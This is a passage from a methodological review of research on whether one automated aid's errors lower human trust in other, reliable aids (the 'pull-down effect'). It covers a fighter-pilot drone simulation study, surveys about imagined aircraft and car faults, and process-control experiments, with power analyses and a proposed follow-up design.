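Joseph Lyons, a scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, told PsyPost that researchers had tested the pull-down effect only in laboratories, so nobody knew whether it would occur among real operators doing realistic work. In 2024, he and four colleagues published *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, which tested the effect with 13 experienced fighter pilots. Some were retired and some active, and they had flown fighters such as the F-16 and the F-35. When one of the drones flying with them made an error, their trust in the other drones did not fall significantly.

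The study was too small to show that experts are immune to the effect, and it differed from the student experiments in several ways besides the participants' expertise.

### Six missions with four drones

Each pilot flew in a cockpit simulator alongside four uncrewed aircraft of a kind the Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. While the team was still collecting data, Mator and Piper described the design in conference slides and gave the sample as 16 pilots, three more than in the published study. Sixteen may have been a target, or the team may have had to exclude some pilots.

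In two of the six missions, all four drones flew without a fault. In each of the other four, one drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the lag, after which an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of every mission, the pilot chose one of the four drones to strike a high-value ground target.

Each pilot contributed 24 observations, one for each drone in each mission. Four of these (17%) were of a drone that lagged, 12 were of reliable drones flying beside a lagging one, and eight were of reliable drones in the fault-free missions. The test for a pull-down compares the 12 with the eight.

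After each mission, the pilots identified any drone that had made an error and rated how severe the error was. They also rated their trust in the drones and how mentally demanding each one had been to use, on seven-point scales. The trust questions came from the Reliance Intentions Scale, which concerns people's willingness to depend on a system. These were still ratings, so the pilots' choice of drone for the strike was the only behavioural measure of trust.

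The team also varied the mix of drones. Some missions had four of one type, called either SNAKE or LION, and others had two of each. The two types supposedly had different capabilities.

### What happened to trust and workload

According to PsyPost, the pilots distinguished the unreliable drone from the reliable ones, and its error did not significantly reduce their trust in the others. Mixing the two types made no detectable difference. PsyPost gives no averages or test statistics for these results, so we can't calculate a spread ratio from its account.

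The pilots found the unreliable drone more demanding than the others, which is unsurprising, since they had to notice its lag and report it. They also reported less workload with drones they trusted more. PsyPost suggests that trust might therefore ease the burden of working with unreliable technology, but an error could produce this correlation on its own by lowering trust and raising workload at the same time. Comparing the pilots' workload for the reliable drones with and without a faulty one nearby would be more informative. If pilots began to watch the reliable drones more closely after an error, those drones should have become more demanding too.

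The strike choice is a poor test of the pull-down effect because the pilot had to send one of the drones. A pilot who had lost the same amount of trust in all three reliable drones would still pick one of them, as would a pilot who had lost none. The choice could show only whether pilots lost more trust in some reliable drones than in others, for example if they avoided the other SNAKE after a SNAKE had lagged.

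Even then, there were few choices to analyse. Suppose two of the four missions with an error used mixed types, and the pilots never sent the drone that had lagged. They would have made 26 choices between one drone of the same type as the one that lagged and two of the other type. If type didn't matter, they would have chosen the drone of the same type about nine times. They would have to choose it four times or fewer for the shortfall to be significant, even on a one-tailed test.

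### How large a fall could 13 pilots reveal?

A simple version of the test compares each pilot's average trust in reliable drones on fault-free missions with the same pilot's average on missions with an error. Subtracting the second average from the first gives that pilot's loss of trust. A paired t-test then checks whether the average loss across pilots differs from zero.

If s is the standard deviation of the 13 losses, the standard error of their average is s/√13, or about 0.28s. With 13 pilots, the average has to be at least 2.18 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, which means a loss of at least 0.60s. If the true loss were that large, the observed loss would still fall below the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true loss has to be about 0.85s.

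The table shows the chance of detecting smaller losses and how many pilots would be needed to raise it to 80%.

| True loss of trust, in standard deviations | Chance of a significant result with 13 pilots | Pilots needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 199 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 34 |
| 0.85 | 80% | 13 |

The experiment would therefore probably have missed a pull-down of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Even if the pilots' average loss had been zero, its 95% confidence interval would have run from −0.60 to 0.60 standard deviations. Only a very large pull-down would be hard to reconcile with that interval.

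Suppose trust in the lagging drone fell by two points on the seven-point scale and pilots pooled halfway (w = 0.5 in the earlier pooling formula). With four drones, the spread ratio is one fifth, so trust in each reliable drone would fall by 0.4 points. If that fall had a standard deviation of one point across pilots, a sample of 13 would have about a one in four chance of producing a significant result. These figures are invented, but they show that quite heavy pooling could go undetected in this experiment.

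Collecting 24 ratings from each pilot helps, because an average of several ratings varies less than a single one. A more elaborate analysis could also use the ratings more efficiently than this simple test. But all 312 ratings still come from only 13 pilots. If some pilots generalise from an error and others don't, only testing more pilots can show how common each response is.

The comparison could also miss a pull-down that lasted from one mission to the next. An error in the first mission might lower trust in every drone for the rest of the session, including in later fault-free missions. Both averages would then fall, and the difference between them would understate the loss of trust. If the order of the missions was random, two pilots in three would have seen an error before their first fault-free mission. A separate group of pilots who never saw an error would solve this problem but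 would require many more participants.

### Expertise is only one possible explanation

If the pilots did lose less trust than students do, their experience may be the reason. Fighter pilots are used to flying in formation and may see one aircraft's lag as a problem with that aircraft alone. Mator and Piper wanted to extend the research beyond undergraduates, and said that failing to find the effect would help explain disagreements between studies. But all the participants were pilots, so the study can't separate the effect of their expertise from that of the task. To do that, an experimenter would have to test students in the same simulator or pilots on the gauge task.

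The realism of the simulator might matter regardless of who uses it. Four drones visibly flying in different positions may be easier to judge separately than four similar gauges. But a realistic cockpit also keeps its user busy, and some researchers expect busy people to generalise more from one aid to the others.

The error was also mild. A drone that falls behind and then catches up has shown both a fault and the ability to recover from it. Its lag has little to do with whether it can hit a target, so a pilot could reasonably go on trusting even that drone with the strike. The students in the four-drone experiment by Walliser and colleagues had a better reason to worry, because they needed their drone to tell friends from enemies and it confused the two. The pilots' severity ratings could help distinguish the effect of a mild fault from that of expertise. If trust in the other drones fell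 only after errors that a pilot considered serious, the mild fault would be the more likely explanation.

Pilots also always learned which drone had lagged, because the battle manager told them if they missed it. They therefore had no reason to doubt the other drones out of uncertainty about which one was at fault. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the same knowledge did not remove the effect in Walliser's experiment. The prompt might even have made some pilots trust the other drones less, because a pilot who learns that he missed one lag may wonder whether he missed others.

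Finally, each pilot saw only four errors in the whole experiment, no more than one per mission. Participants in the gauge experiments probably saw many more. Those in the smart home experiment saw about as few as the pilots, and there was no significant pull-down there either. Frequent errors may be necessary for a pull-down in tasks like these, although people in the survey by Rice and colleagues lost trust in other equipment after imagining a single fault. Researchers could test this fairly easily by varying the number of errors in the simulator from one per mission to perhaps five.

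Before the missions, the pilots answered six questions about beliefs that might explain differences between them, including whether an automated system that makes an error is broken. A pilot who believes this might stop trusting a drone after one lag, and perhaps the drones beside it too. With 13 pilots, however, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between such beliefs and the loss of trust only if it was about 0.7 or stronger.

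### Why mixing the drones made no difference

Lyons told PsyPost he was surprised that the types had no apparent influence on what the pilots thought or did. He suggested that the scenario may not have given them enough reason to care about the difference. A pilot could send any of the four drones to bomb the same target, so it mattered little which two were called LION.

The team hoped that mixing types of drone would reduce the pull-down, but no significant pull-down appeared in the uniform missions. The result therefore doesn't show whether distinct types would help people who do generalise. PsyPost goes too far in saying that the study suggests the effect "can be mitigated", because the pilots may never have had the problem, or may have had it to a degree that the experiment could not detect.

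Lyons was more careful, telling PsyPost that the team had found no evidence in this setting that a bad experience with one technology worsens people's opinions of similar ones. He also stressed that this was one small study and that other researchers needed to replicate it with other people and in other fields.

### Later studies with military pilots

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication with professional operators. Three later projects have studied military aviators with several drones or several automated tasks, but none reports testing whether an error by one aid reduces trust in another.

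The Air Force's follow-up on drone types, *Evaluating Pilots’ Autonomous Collaborative Platform Command Decisions* (Myers, 2025), describes an experiment in which pilots commanded four uncrewed aircraft against surface-to-air missile sites. Each pilot flew two 45-minute missions, one starting with four identical aircraft and the other with four that carried different amounts of fuel, ammunition and missiles. Unlike a difference in name, these differences matter when a pilot decides which aircraft to send. Myers mentions neither faulty aircraft nor trust ratings, and gives no results. Adding a fault to one aircraft in some missions would make the experiment a much better test of whether pilots generalise less between different types.

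Scielzo and Lin (2025), researchers at the simulation company CAE USA, came closer to separating expertise from the task. Their CAE-funded study, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in the same F-16 simulator. Participants commanded four uncrewed aircraft, whose sensors jointly produced a confidence score for each possible target, and rated their trust on a five-point scale throughout each mission. Trust averaged 3.82 in missions where the scores were accurate, at least at first, and 2.37 in missions where they were inaccurate from the start.

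Participants could look up what each aircraft's sensors had detected, but they rated only the system as a whole, so the experiment couldn't measure a pull-down. If one aircraft had supplied the bad data and participants had rated each of the four separately, Scielzo and Lin could have compared pilots with novices directly. Even then, with 14 people in each group, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.1 standard deviations.

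The pilots in the CAE study also scored higher than the novices on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology, with averages of 3.96 and 3.58 out of 5. That might make professionals slower to stop trusting a drone after an error. But the pilots were 50 years old on average and the novices about 33, and older participants tended to score higher, though not significantly. Any later comparison of pilots with students will also confound age with profession unless the experimenter matches the groups by age.

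Ratings may also be a poor guide to which aids pilots will use. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 active-duty military aviators four simulated flying tasks at once. Automation was available for each task and was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to hand over the tracking and resource-management tasks voluntarily, and more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when their workload was high.

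With 17 people, Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Still, a replication of the fighter-pilot study should also record how often pilots look at each reliable drone, or how quickly they let it act without checking it. Either measure could reveal a loss of trust too small to change a single choice at the end of the mission.

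## Surveys about imagined equipment failures

The fighter pilots showed no significant pull-down after seeing drones make errors, but people have reported losing trust in working equipment after only reading about a fault. For *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* (2014), Winter, Rice and Reid asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour commercial flight. In one version, an alarm sounds and the oxygen masks drop. The pilot then explains that the automation operating the masks has failed and that there is no emergency. The control group read the same story without the fault.

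Everyone then rated their trust in the automation behind five devices: the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back video screen. The scale ran from −3 for extreme distrust to +3 for extreme trust. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay.

People who had imagined the fault trusted the five devices less on average (p = .003). Winter and colleagues write that in most cases trust in the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks, which would mean a spread ratio close to 1. They show the average for each device only in a chart and report no separate tests. A test of whether some devices lost more trust than others was not quite significant (p = .066), so the falls may have been equal, but the survey doesn't establish this.

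### Larger effects among Americans

Rice and colleagues gave the same flight story to 94 Americans and a story about a rental car to another 120. In the car story, the low-fuel warning light comes on during a long drive, but the driver stops and finds the tank almost full. Participants who read the car story rated the fuel light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

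The table compares the three surveys using partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once variation due to the other factors is removed.

| Source of variation in trust | Europeans, flight | Americans, flight | Americans, rental car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the story had a fault | .09 | .37 | .33 |
| Which device people rated | .001 | .30 | .31 |
| Interaction of the two | .02 | .29 | .30 |

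Rice and colleagues took the American results as a replication of system-wide trust. But all three rows could show significant effects even if trust were perfectly component-specific and fell only for the failed device. If the control group rated every device at 2, and the other group rated the masks at −2 and everything else at 2, the fault would lower average trust from 2 to 1.2, and the interaction would be large because only trust in the masks had changed.

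Rice and colleagues report no separate tests for the working devices, and they too present the device averages only in charts.

### Did the working devices lose trust?

The article's F statistics give an indirect answer. An F statistic divides the variation due to a factor by the background variation. If only the failed device had lost trust, the fault and the interaction would account for equal variation after adjusting for the number of devices. But some people trust all devices more than other people do, which adds to the background variation for the fault and not for the interaction, so the fault should have the smaller F.

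It had the larger one in both studies (53.1 versus 38.2 for the flight and 57.0 versus 51.2 for the car). People must therefore have lost trust in the working devices too, unless their ratings of different devices were almost unrelated.

The same reasoning gives a rough spread ratio. If s is the spread ratio and r is the average correlation between a person's ratings of two devices, then with five devices

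F for the fault / F for the interaction ≈ ((1 + 4s) / (1 − s))² × (1 − r) / (1 + 4r)

Rice and colleagues don't report the correlation r, but a similar questionnaire gives a rough idea of it. In *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019) asked participants to rate ten people and devices on a flight. The internal consistency of those ratings implies an average correlation between 0.4 and 0.6.

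| Correlation between ratings | Spread ratio, flight | Spread ratio, rental car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

So the working devices probably lost about a quarter as much trust as the failed one. The formula assumes that all four lost the same amount and that ratings varied equally in both groups. If the four lost different amounts, their average loss was somewhat larger than the table suggests.

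With a correlation of 0.5, trust in the failed device (the fuel light or the masks) fell by nearly three standard deviations. Trust in each working device fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, which was a quarter as much but still a substantial loss.

The Europeans reacted much less to the failed masks than the Americans did. Their trust in the masks probably fell by less than one standard deviation, if the two groups were about the same size. Their trust in the working devices fell no further than the Americans', so their high spread ratio seems to come from a mild reaction to the fault itself. Some of them may have been clicking the same answer for every device, which would help explain why participants across both groups trusted the video screen and the landing gear almost equally.

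Mehta and Rice provide the direct test that the other two articles lack. Their 392 participants, half from the United States and half from India, read the story about the masks. In one analysis, they averaged each person's ratings of the four working devices, leaving out the masks. People who had imagined the fault gave lower average ratings, by about 1.2 standard deviations for Americans and 0.7 for Indians (correlations of −.52 and −.35). This is clear evidence of a pull-down in ratings, although an average can't show whether trust fell for every device or only some.

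*Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation* (Winter, Rice and colleagues, 2016) also reports the effect for aircraft and rental cars, with 782 participants from the same two countries. The abstract includes no effect sizes and no information on whether any participants also took part in the other surveys. Stephen Rice co-wrote all of these articles, so they show that his group can obtain the result repeatedly with much the same questionnaire, but they are not independent replications.

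### Distrust of the whole airline

Mehta and Rice also asked about trust in the pilot, co-pilot, flight attendants, maintenance manager and chief executive. Participants trusted these people less as a group after imagining the mask failure. The correlations were −.44 for Americans and −.32 for Indians, not much weaker than those for the working devices.

Mehta and colleagues then gave 400 new participants a reversed story, in which the aircraft descends unexpectedly and the pilot admits that he made a mistake. Trust in the automated devices fell, with correlations of −.48 for Americans and −.26 for Indians. On average, participants did not show a contrast effect, in which the pilot's mistake would have made machines seem the safer choice.

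Either a general dislike of the flight or a reasonable suspicion that the airline is badly run would explain why distrust spreads from machines to people and back. The suspicion is reasonable because the same mechanics probably service the masks and the landing gear, and a company that neglects one may neglect the other. A renter could think the same about the company that owns the car. Winter and colleagues, however, call it "to some extent, illogical" to assume that the failed component is related to the others.

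Researchers could easily remove the suspicion of poor maintenance by having the pilot in the story explain that the airline had maintained the masks perfectly but the manufacturer had supplied one bad sensor. If people still lost as much trust in the landing gear, dislike would be the better explanation. Another control group could imagine something unpleasant unrelated to the airline's competence, such as a noisy passenger in the next seat.

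### Negative feelings as a predictor

To find out who is most prone to the pull-down effect, Rice and colleagues also asked participants about themselves after the trust ratings, including their age, income, education, fear of flying and experience with automation. The only answer that predicted loss of trust in the working devices was how negatively people felt when automated devices failed. It accounted for 21% of the variation in the flight study and 18% in the car study. They conclude that these feelings appear to drive the effect "to a large degree".

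The calculation of loss undermines this conclusion. Nobody rated the devices before reading about the fault, so Rice and colleagues calculated each person's "loss" by subtracting their rating from the control group's average. That average is the same for everyone who rates a given device, so people's losses differ only because their ratings do, and a regression on the raw ratings would have explained the same 21%. Someone who has always distrusted autopilots would appear to have lost a great deal of trust, even if the story had not affected their trust.

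The result could therefore simply reflect that people who dislike faulty automation trust automation less in general. The control group's answers could settle this. If negative feelings were linked to low trust just as strongly among people who had imagined no fault, those feelings would have little to do with the pull-down. A much stronger link in the group that had imagined the fault would support Rice and colleagues' interpretation.

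Question order is another problem. People who have just imagined a failure and lowered their ratings of a set of devices may describe themselves as more negative about failures than they would have before. Asking about their feelings first, preferably on an earlier day, would avoid this.

Rice and colleagues also go too far when they infer from null results that the effect occurs regardless of gender, age or income. The regressions covered only the people who had imagined a fault, about 49 in the flight study and 61 in the car study. Samples that small have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least about 0.39 and 0.35 respectively, so the regressions could easily have missed weaker links with age or fear of flying.

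The car study contains a reporting error as well. In a regression with one predictor, F should equal the square of t. The flight results obey this rule, but the car results don't:

| Car study, loss of trust in | t | t² | Reported F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed fuel light | 3.16 | 9.99 | 14.55 |
| Working devices | 3.64 | 13.25 | 19.80 |

The F values are probably wrong, because the t values agree with the reported coefficients and with the 15% and 18% of variation explained. The correct F values would still be significant, so the error doesn't change the conclusion.

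Mehta and Rice instead examined emotion by asking people how they felt about the imagined flight. Once they controlled for these feelings, the link between the fault and trust in the working devices shrank from −.52 to −.13 among Americans and from −.35 to −.18 among Indians. Feelings could account for about three quarters of the American effect and half of the Indian one. But people may also have felt bad about the flight because they no longer trusted the aircraft, which would fit the same statistics.

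Emotion explained less of the loss of trust in a survey about a real accident. In *Consumer Trust Ratings After an Airline Accident* (2015), Winter, Rice and colleagues had 402 Americans and Indians read about either the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 or an uneventful flight, and then rate their trust in seven airlines. People who read about the crash trusted the airlines less overall. Feelings accounted for at least part of the drop for three of the seven airlines among Americans and for none among Indians. This result makes feelings less convincing as a general explanation, but it doesn't rule out an emotional reaction to dropped masks, because a fatal crash may give people reasons for distrust that don't depend on their mood.

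### What an imagined fault can show

The survey participants had no performance record for the working devices, so their ratings are expectations. The surveys are therefore useful for studying what people assume about a set of devices before seeing any of them work. Neither workload nor forgetting which device had failed can explain the ratings.

Unlike the gauge aids, the devices did very different jobs, as a fuel light and power steering do. Lopez and colleagues list the survey by Rice and colleagues among the studies in which people generalised despite attempts to make the components easy to tell apart. The ratings fit that description, but people with no other information about a car's brakes have more reason to generalise than people who have seen an aid give dozens of correct answers.

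The choice of fault limits how far the findings apply. Both stories about equipment involved a false alarm, and Rice and colleagues call for research on misses, which could frighten people more. For example, a driver could run out of fuel if the fuel light failed to come on. The failing device also never varied within a story, so the surveys can't show whether the effect depends on which device fails. Passengers might lose trust in the landing gear after the oxygen masks fail but not after a video screen freezes.

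The questionnaire may also have encouraged people to generalise. Someone who reads about a fault and then rates four other devices could reasonably infer that the fault is supposed to affect those ratings. The control group received no such hint, so comparing the groups doesn't remove its influence. The articles list the failed device first, and if the questionnaires did the same, a low rating for it could have lowered the ratings that followed.

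Rice and colleagues expect actual operators to behave much as the ratings suggest, but the gap between ratings and use in the smart-home experiment is a reason for caution. A passenger also has no way to act on distrust of the landing gear. Trust ratings don't show whether such a person would fly with another airline, or whether a driver would switch off the cruise control.

People in these surveys also couldn't learn from experience, because they gave their ratings straight after reading the story, before they could see the autopilot or the brakes work. A real driver who began to doubt the brakes because of a faulty fuel light would find out at the next junction that they were fine.

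## Whether the effect lasts over repeated blocks and sessions

Unlike the survey participants, an operator who works with the same aids every day has time to reconsider how much to trust them. The pull-down might fade while the faulty aid is still making errors, as the operator learns that the other aids are accurate, or it might fade only after someone repairs the faulty aid. Any effect that remains at the end of one day might also carry over to the next.

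Experiments with several aids have barely tested whether the pull-down effect lasts. The closest evidence on learning comes from Foroughi and colleagues, whose participants never learned to check the least reliable display most, but that experiment couldn't measure a pull-down. Lopez and colleagues made one smart-home aid unreliable in the second block and ended the experiment after that block, so participants never used a repaired version. No gauge or drone experiment seems to have retested people on another day to see whether a pull-down had lasted.

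### Three days in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Some older experiments on process control followed people for longer. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated plant with two pumps and a heater. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Pump faults occurred on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

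Lopez and colleagues cite this experiment and its 1994 successor as evidence of component-specific trust, because trust in one subsystem could change independently of trust in the others. But neither they nor Yang and colleagues mention a group whose pumps never failed. A general rise in trust could therefore have hidden a pull-down, as it could have in the smart-home experiment.

Trust in the second, working pump would be more informative than trust in the heater, because an operator has more reason to expect one pump's fault in another pump. If trust fell for the second pump but not for the heater, operators would be generalising by type of machine. If it fell for neither, there would be much stronger evidence that operators trust each machine separately. Neither summary reports trust in the pump and trust in the heater separately.

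The experiment differed from the gauge studies in more than length. Participants could take over a pump they distrusted, whereas people in the gauge tasks could overrule an aid but still received its advice. Participants also apparently met only two faults, whereas an aid that is 70% reliable makes 15 errors in 50 trials. The first fault came after 25 trials without one, which may matter more than the number of days. A person who has watched the heater work 25 times has less reason to doubt it after a pump fault than someone who meets a faulty aid and a perfect one at the same time.

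John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), describes four experiments with the same kind of plant. In the first, faults affected trust over several trials, whether they were transient or continuous. In the second, a model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how people used the three automatic controllers. Trust ratings therefore seem to have predicted behaviour better here than in the smart home, although self-confidence also mattered, since an operator can trust the heater as much as ever and still prefer to run it by hand.

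The operators in the fourth experiment checked untrusted automation more often than trusted automation, whereas Foroughi's participants spread their checks evenly. Lee's operators may have learned to direct their attention after longer practice, but the tasks differ too much to tell.

### Distrust within one component

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments that tested the spread of distrust more directly, using a simulated process-control task. Distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but did not spread to an independent component in the same system or to other systems.

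The two functions were probably the pump's control and its display, since a later replication varied both. It is reasonable for distrust of one to spread to the other, because an operator can't easily confirm that the control is right when the display is wrong, and the same electronics may serve both. Whether this counts as a pull-down depends on whether the control and display are treated as two aids or one. The result would be called system-wide trust if they are two aids, and component-specific trust if the whole pump is one.

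Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the system's overall performance. This makes it harder to argue that distrust stayed within one component because the faults were too mild to notice, which could still explain the result for the fighter pilots. They report that trust changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions, so a general rise in trust is less likely to have hidden a pull-down than in Lee and Moray's experiment. Their abstract doesn't give the number of operators or the margin of error on trust in the independent component, and a small sample could have missed a modest fall.

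Nobody appears to have repeated the test of independent components in *Trust in automation. Part II*. FORRT's page on the paper, in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, from 2021, and records it as failed. According to Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith*, the result that failed to replicate was that trust begins as faith, then comes to depend on dependability and finally on predictability. The failed replication is therefore little evidence for or against the pull-down effect.

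*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) probably describes the same replication in more detail. The replication used a reprogrammed pasteurisation plant and 12 male students. Like the fighter-pilot study, it was too small to reliably detect anything but a large change in trust. Jieun Lee also concluded that failures can have relatively little effect on trust in process-control tasks. Anyone who repeats the test of spread should first check that the fault lowers trust in the faulty component itself. If it hardly does, there is little distrust to spread, and a null result for the other components wouldn't show whether it can.

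Reviews of trust in automation often cite a third set of process-control experiments, reported in *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), which compared trust in automation with trust in human partners. Trust was related to how operators allocated tasks in both cases, but less strongly with human partners. In the second experiment, operators who worked with a person also considered how trustworthy they thought they seemed to that person. The abstract does not mention whether distrust of one partner affects trust in another, so the study supports neither side of the dispute. It does make one of Ross's results less surprising, because if trust guides people's behaviour less when they work with other people, trust in a human teammate can rise while agreement with that teammate falls slightly.

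### How a pull-down could last without being permanent

Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as a function of trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and the occurrence of a fault. Adding earlier trials to the model did not improve its fit, according to Raeth and Reising (1998), whose US Air Force report, *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, was reviewed by both Lee and Moray. A single fault can still affect many later ratings, by less each time, because each trial's trust carries over into the next.

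The same arithmetic can describe trust in a reliable aid. Suppose each error by its neighbour removes s points of trust, and a share c of the accumulated loss carries over from one trial to the next. If the neighbour makes an error on a share f of trials, the average loss settles at

s × f / (1 − c)

This example uses invented values of 5 points for s, 80% for c and 30% for f. An isolated error lowers trust in the reliable aid by 5 points, and the loss shrinks to about 2.6 points after three trials and about half a point after ten. With errors on 30% of trials, the loss levels off at an average of 7.5 points, because new errors then remove trust as fast as it returns. Once someone repairs the neighbour, the loss drops below one point within ten trials.

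In this model, the pull-down lasts as long as the faulty aid keeps making errors, then nearly vanishes. An operator who suspects a shared fault would instead regain trust in the reliable aids before the faulty one is repaired. So an experimenter can't use a steady pull-down over 200 trials with a faulty aid to predict how long the effect would last after a repair.

The model also includes the number of trials but not the time between them, so it predicts that an operator who ends one session with a 7.5-point loss of trust will start the next with the same loss. If irritation fades overnight, though, part of the loss may disappear without new evidence. Lee and Moray's three days of ratings should include two overnight breaks, so a reanalysis could at least show how trust in each component changed between sessions.

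Raeth and Reising changed the model to use a weighted average of several previous trials instead of only the last one. They thought this was necessary to represent the danger of combat and differences between pilots, but they based the change on their reading of the literature, not on new data from pilots. The idea that a fault affects pilots' trust for longer when they are in danger is therefore still a guess.

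### Experience with a single aid

Experiments with a single aid give better evidence about learning and recovery, but only for the aid that failed. Yang and colleagues had 75 people do 40 trials of a picture-recognition task with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants answered alone, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust. An error lowered trust more than a correct recommendation raised it.

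The size of each change in trust also depended on how well people did without the aid. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. After a pull-down, a reliable aid on an easy gauge may therefore regain trust slowly, because the operator already knows the answer and learns little from the aid's agreement. Trust in an aid on a difficult gauge might recover faster if the operator finds out which answer was right.

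Trust can fail to recover after a long run of errors. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people whether briefly displayed images contained more blue or more orange, with an aid that made a recommendation on each of 300 trials. One group's trust declined even though the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, trust increased when the aid's reliability rose from 70% to 100%.

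The first group started with an aid that was right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing between two colours. They also received no feedback on whether the aid was right, and the colours were split 51 to 49, so many of them may not have noticed the improvement. The comparison between starting levels is only suggestive, because Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the 70% group later, for a separate experiment, and in the first block that group trusted its aid less than the other group did. Gauge experiments usually set the faulty aid at 70%, so the more hopeful result, from the 70% group, is the closer match. The smart-home experiment used an aid at 60%, a level that neither result covers.

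Jieun Lee reports that trust lost after a fault can recover with further error-free experience. That conclusion seems to rest largely on a driving-simulator study that compared trust ratings before a failure, just after it and after a later drive. This study also measured trust in the machine that failed.

People can also come to depend more on an aid that never improves. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students steered a simulated drone while an aid warned them of people in photographs. They could see only one task at a time, so checking the photographs meant leaving the steering display. The aid was right on 80 of the 100 trials. The table shows how often participants followed it without checking, and how many did so more than 90% or less than 10% of the time.

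| | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Followed alarms without checking | 29% | 54% |
| Followed silences without checking | 44% | 65% |
| People who almost always did so for alarms | 4 | 16 |
| People who almost never did so for alarms | 19 | 15 |
| People who almost always did so for silences | 8 | 20 |
| People who almost never did so for silences | 9 | 6 |

Steering improved over the session, while scores on the detection task stayed about the same. Participants had apparently found that checking was not worth the time.

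Fewer checks on the reliable aid don't necessarily mean that the pull-down has faded. People may check everything less as they get used to a task, even if they still doubt that aid. Only a control group with no faulty aid can separate the effect of getting used to the task from a recovery of trust. The averages are also misleading. By the last quarter, the students followed an average of 54% of alarms without checking, but 31 of the 41 did so almost always or almost never. A lasting pull-down in the average could similarly come from a minority who keep checking every aid while everyone else recovers completely.

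### Why the reliable aid may recover differently

When an unreliable aid is repaired, the operator can see that it has stopped making errors. The reliable aid beside it was right on every trial before the repair and still is, so the operator sees no change in its performance. If that record didn't prevent the pull-down, more correct trials may not reverse it.

Once the faulty aid is repaired, trust in the reliable aid beside it could recover faster than trust in the repaired one. The reliable aid made no errors, and someone who had doubted it only because of the faulty aid would have no reason to keep doubting it after the repair. Single-aid experiments can't test this because they have no second aid.

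A pull-down that fades in the laboratory might last in a workplace where people can leave an aid switched off. Muir and Moray's operators did the job by hand when they distrusted the automation. Someone who does this with a reliable aid will stop seeing it succeed, and so could distrust it indefinitely. In a gauge task, the aid keeps giving people correct advice whether or not they want it.

### An experiment that could answer the question

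A good test would need three groups, each with the same four gauges. In the control group, all four aids are always right. In the second group, one aid falls to 70% reliability after the first block and stays there. In the third, the same aid falls to 70% for two blocks and then returns to 100%. Everyone comes back a week later for another session. Comparing the second group with the control shows whether people learn to trust the reliable aids despite the other aid's continuing errors, and comparing the third group with both shows the effect of the repair.

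The predictions differ enough to be worth testing. The table shows the loss of estimated reliability, in percentage points, for each perfect aid at the end of each block, assuming full pooling and blocks of equal length.

| What the operator averages | Block 1, no fault | Block 2, fault | Block 3, fault | Block 4, repaired | Block 5, repaired | Start of return session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
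| Whole record | 0 | 3.75 | 5 | 3.75 | 3 | 3 |
| Latest block only | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole record, aid never repaired | 0 | 3.75 | 5 | 5.6 | 6 | 6 |

Participants should rate every aid separately several times in each block, and again at the start of the return session before they see any aid work. A rating taken after even 20 trials would mix what they remembered with what they had just relearned. The gauges should stay hidden until the participant presses a key, as the photographs did in the four-drone experiment, so the computer can record each check. Participants also need to be told the correct answer after every trial, because otherwise the experimenter can't tell a lasting bias from a failure to notice the repair.

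Ratings alone would probably be too imprecise to detect a 3-point loss at the start of the return session. If they varied between people as much as they did in the smart home, an 80% chance of detecting that loss would take roughly 2,500 people per group. Agreement with correct alarms varied far less in the single-gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, so about 30 people per group might be enough with that measure, or about 140 if agreement with correct silences were measured instead. These two smaller figures assume that agreement falls point for point with estimated reliability and that the return session has enough trials to measure agreement well.

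Some participants won't return for a second session a week later. If those who disliked the faulty aid most are the most likely to drop out, the pull-down will seem to fade between sessions even if nobody's trust has changed. The experimenter should compare the first-session scores of those who return with those of people who don't, and measure the change only in people who attended both sessions.
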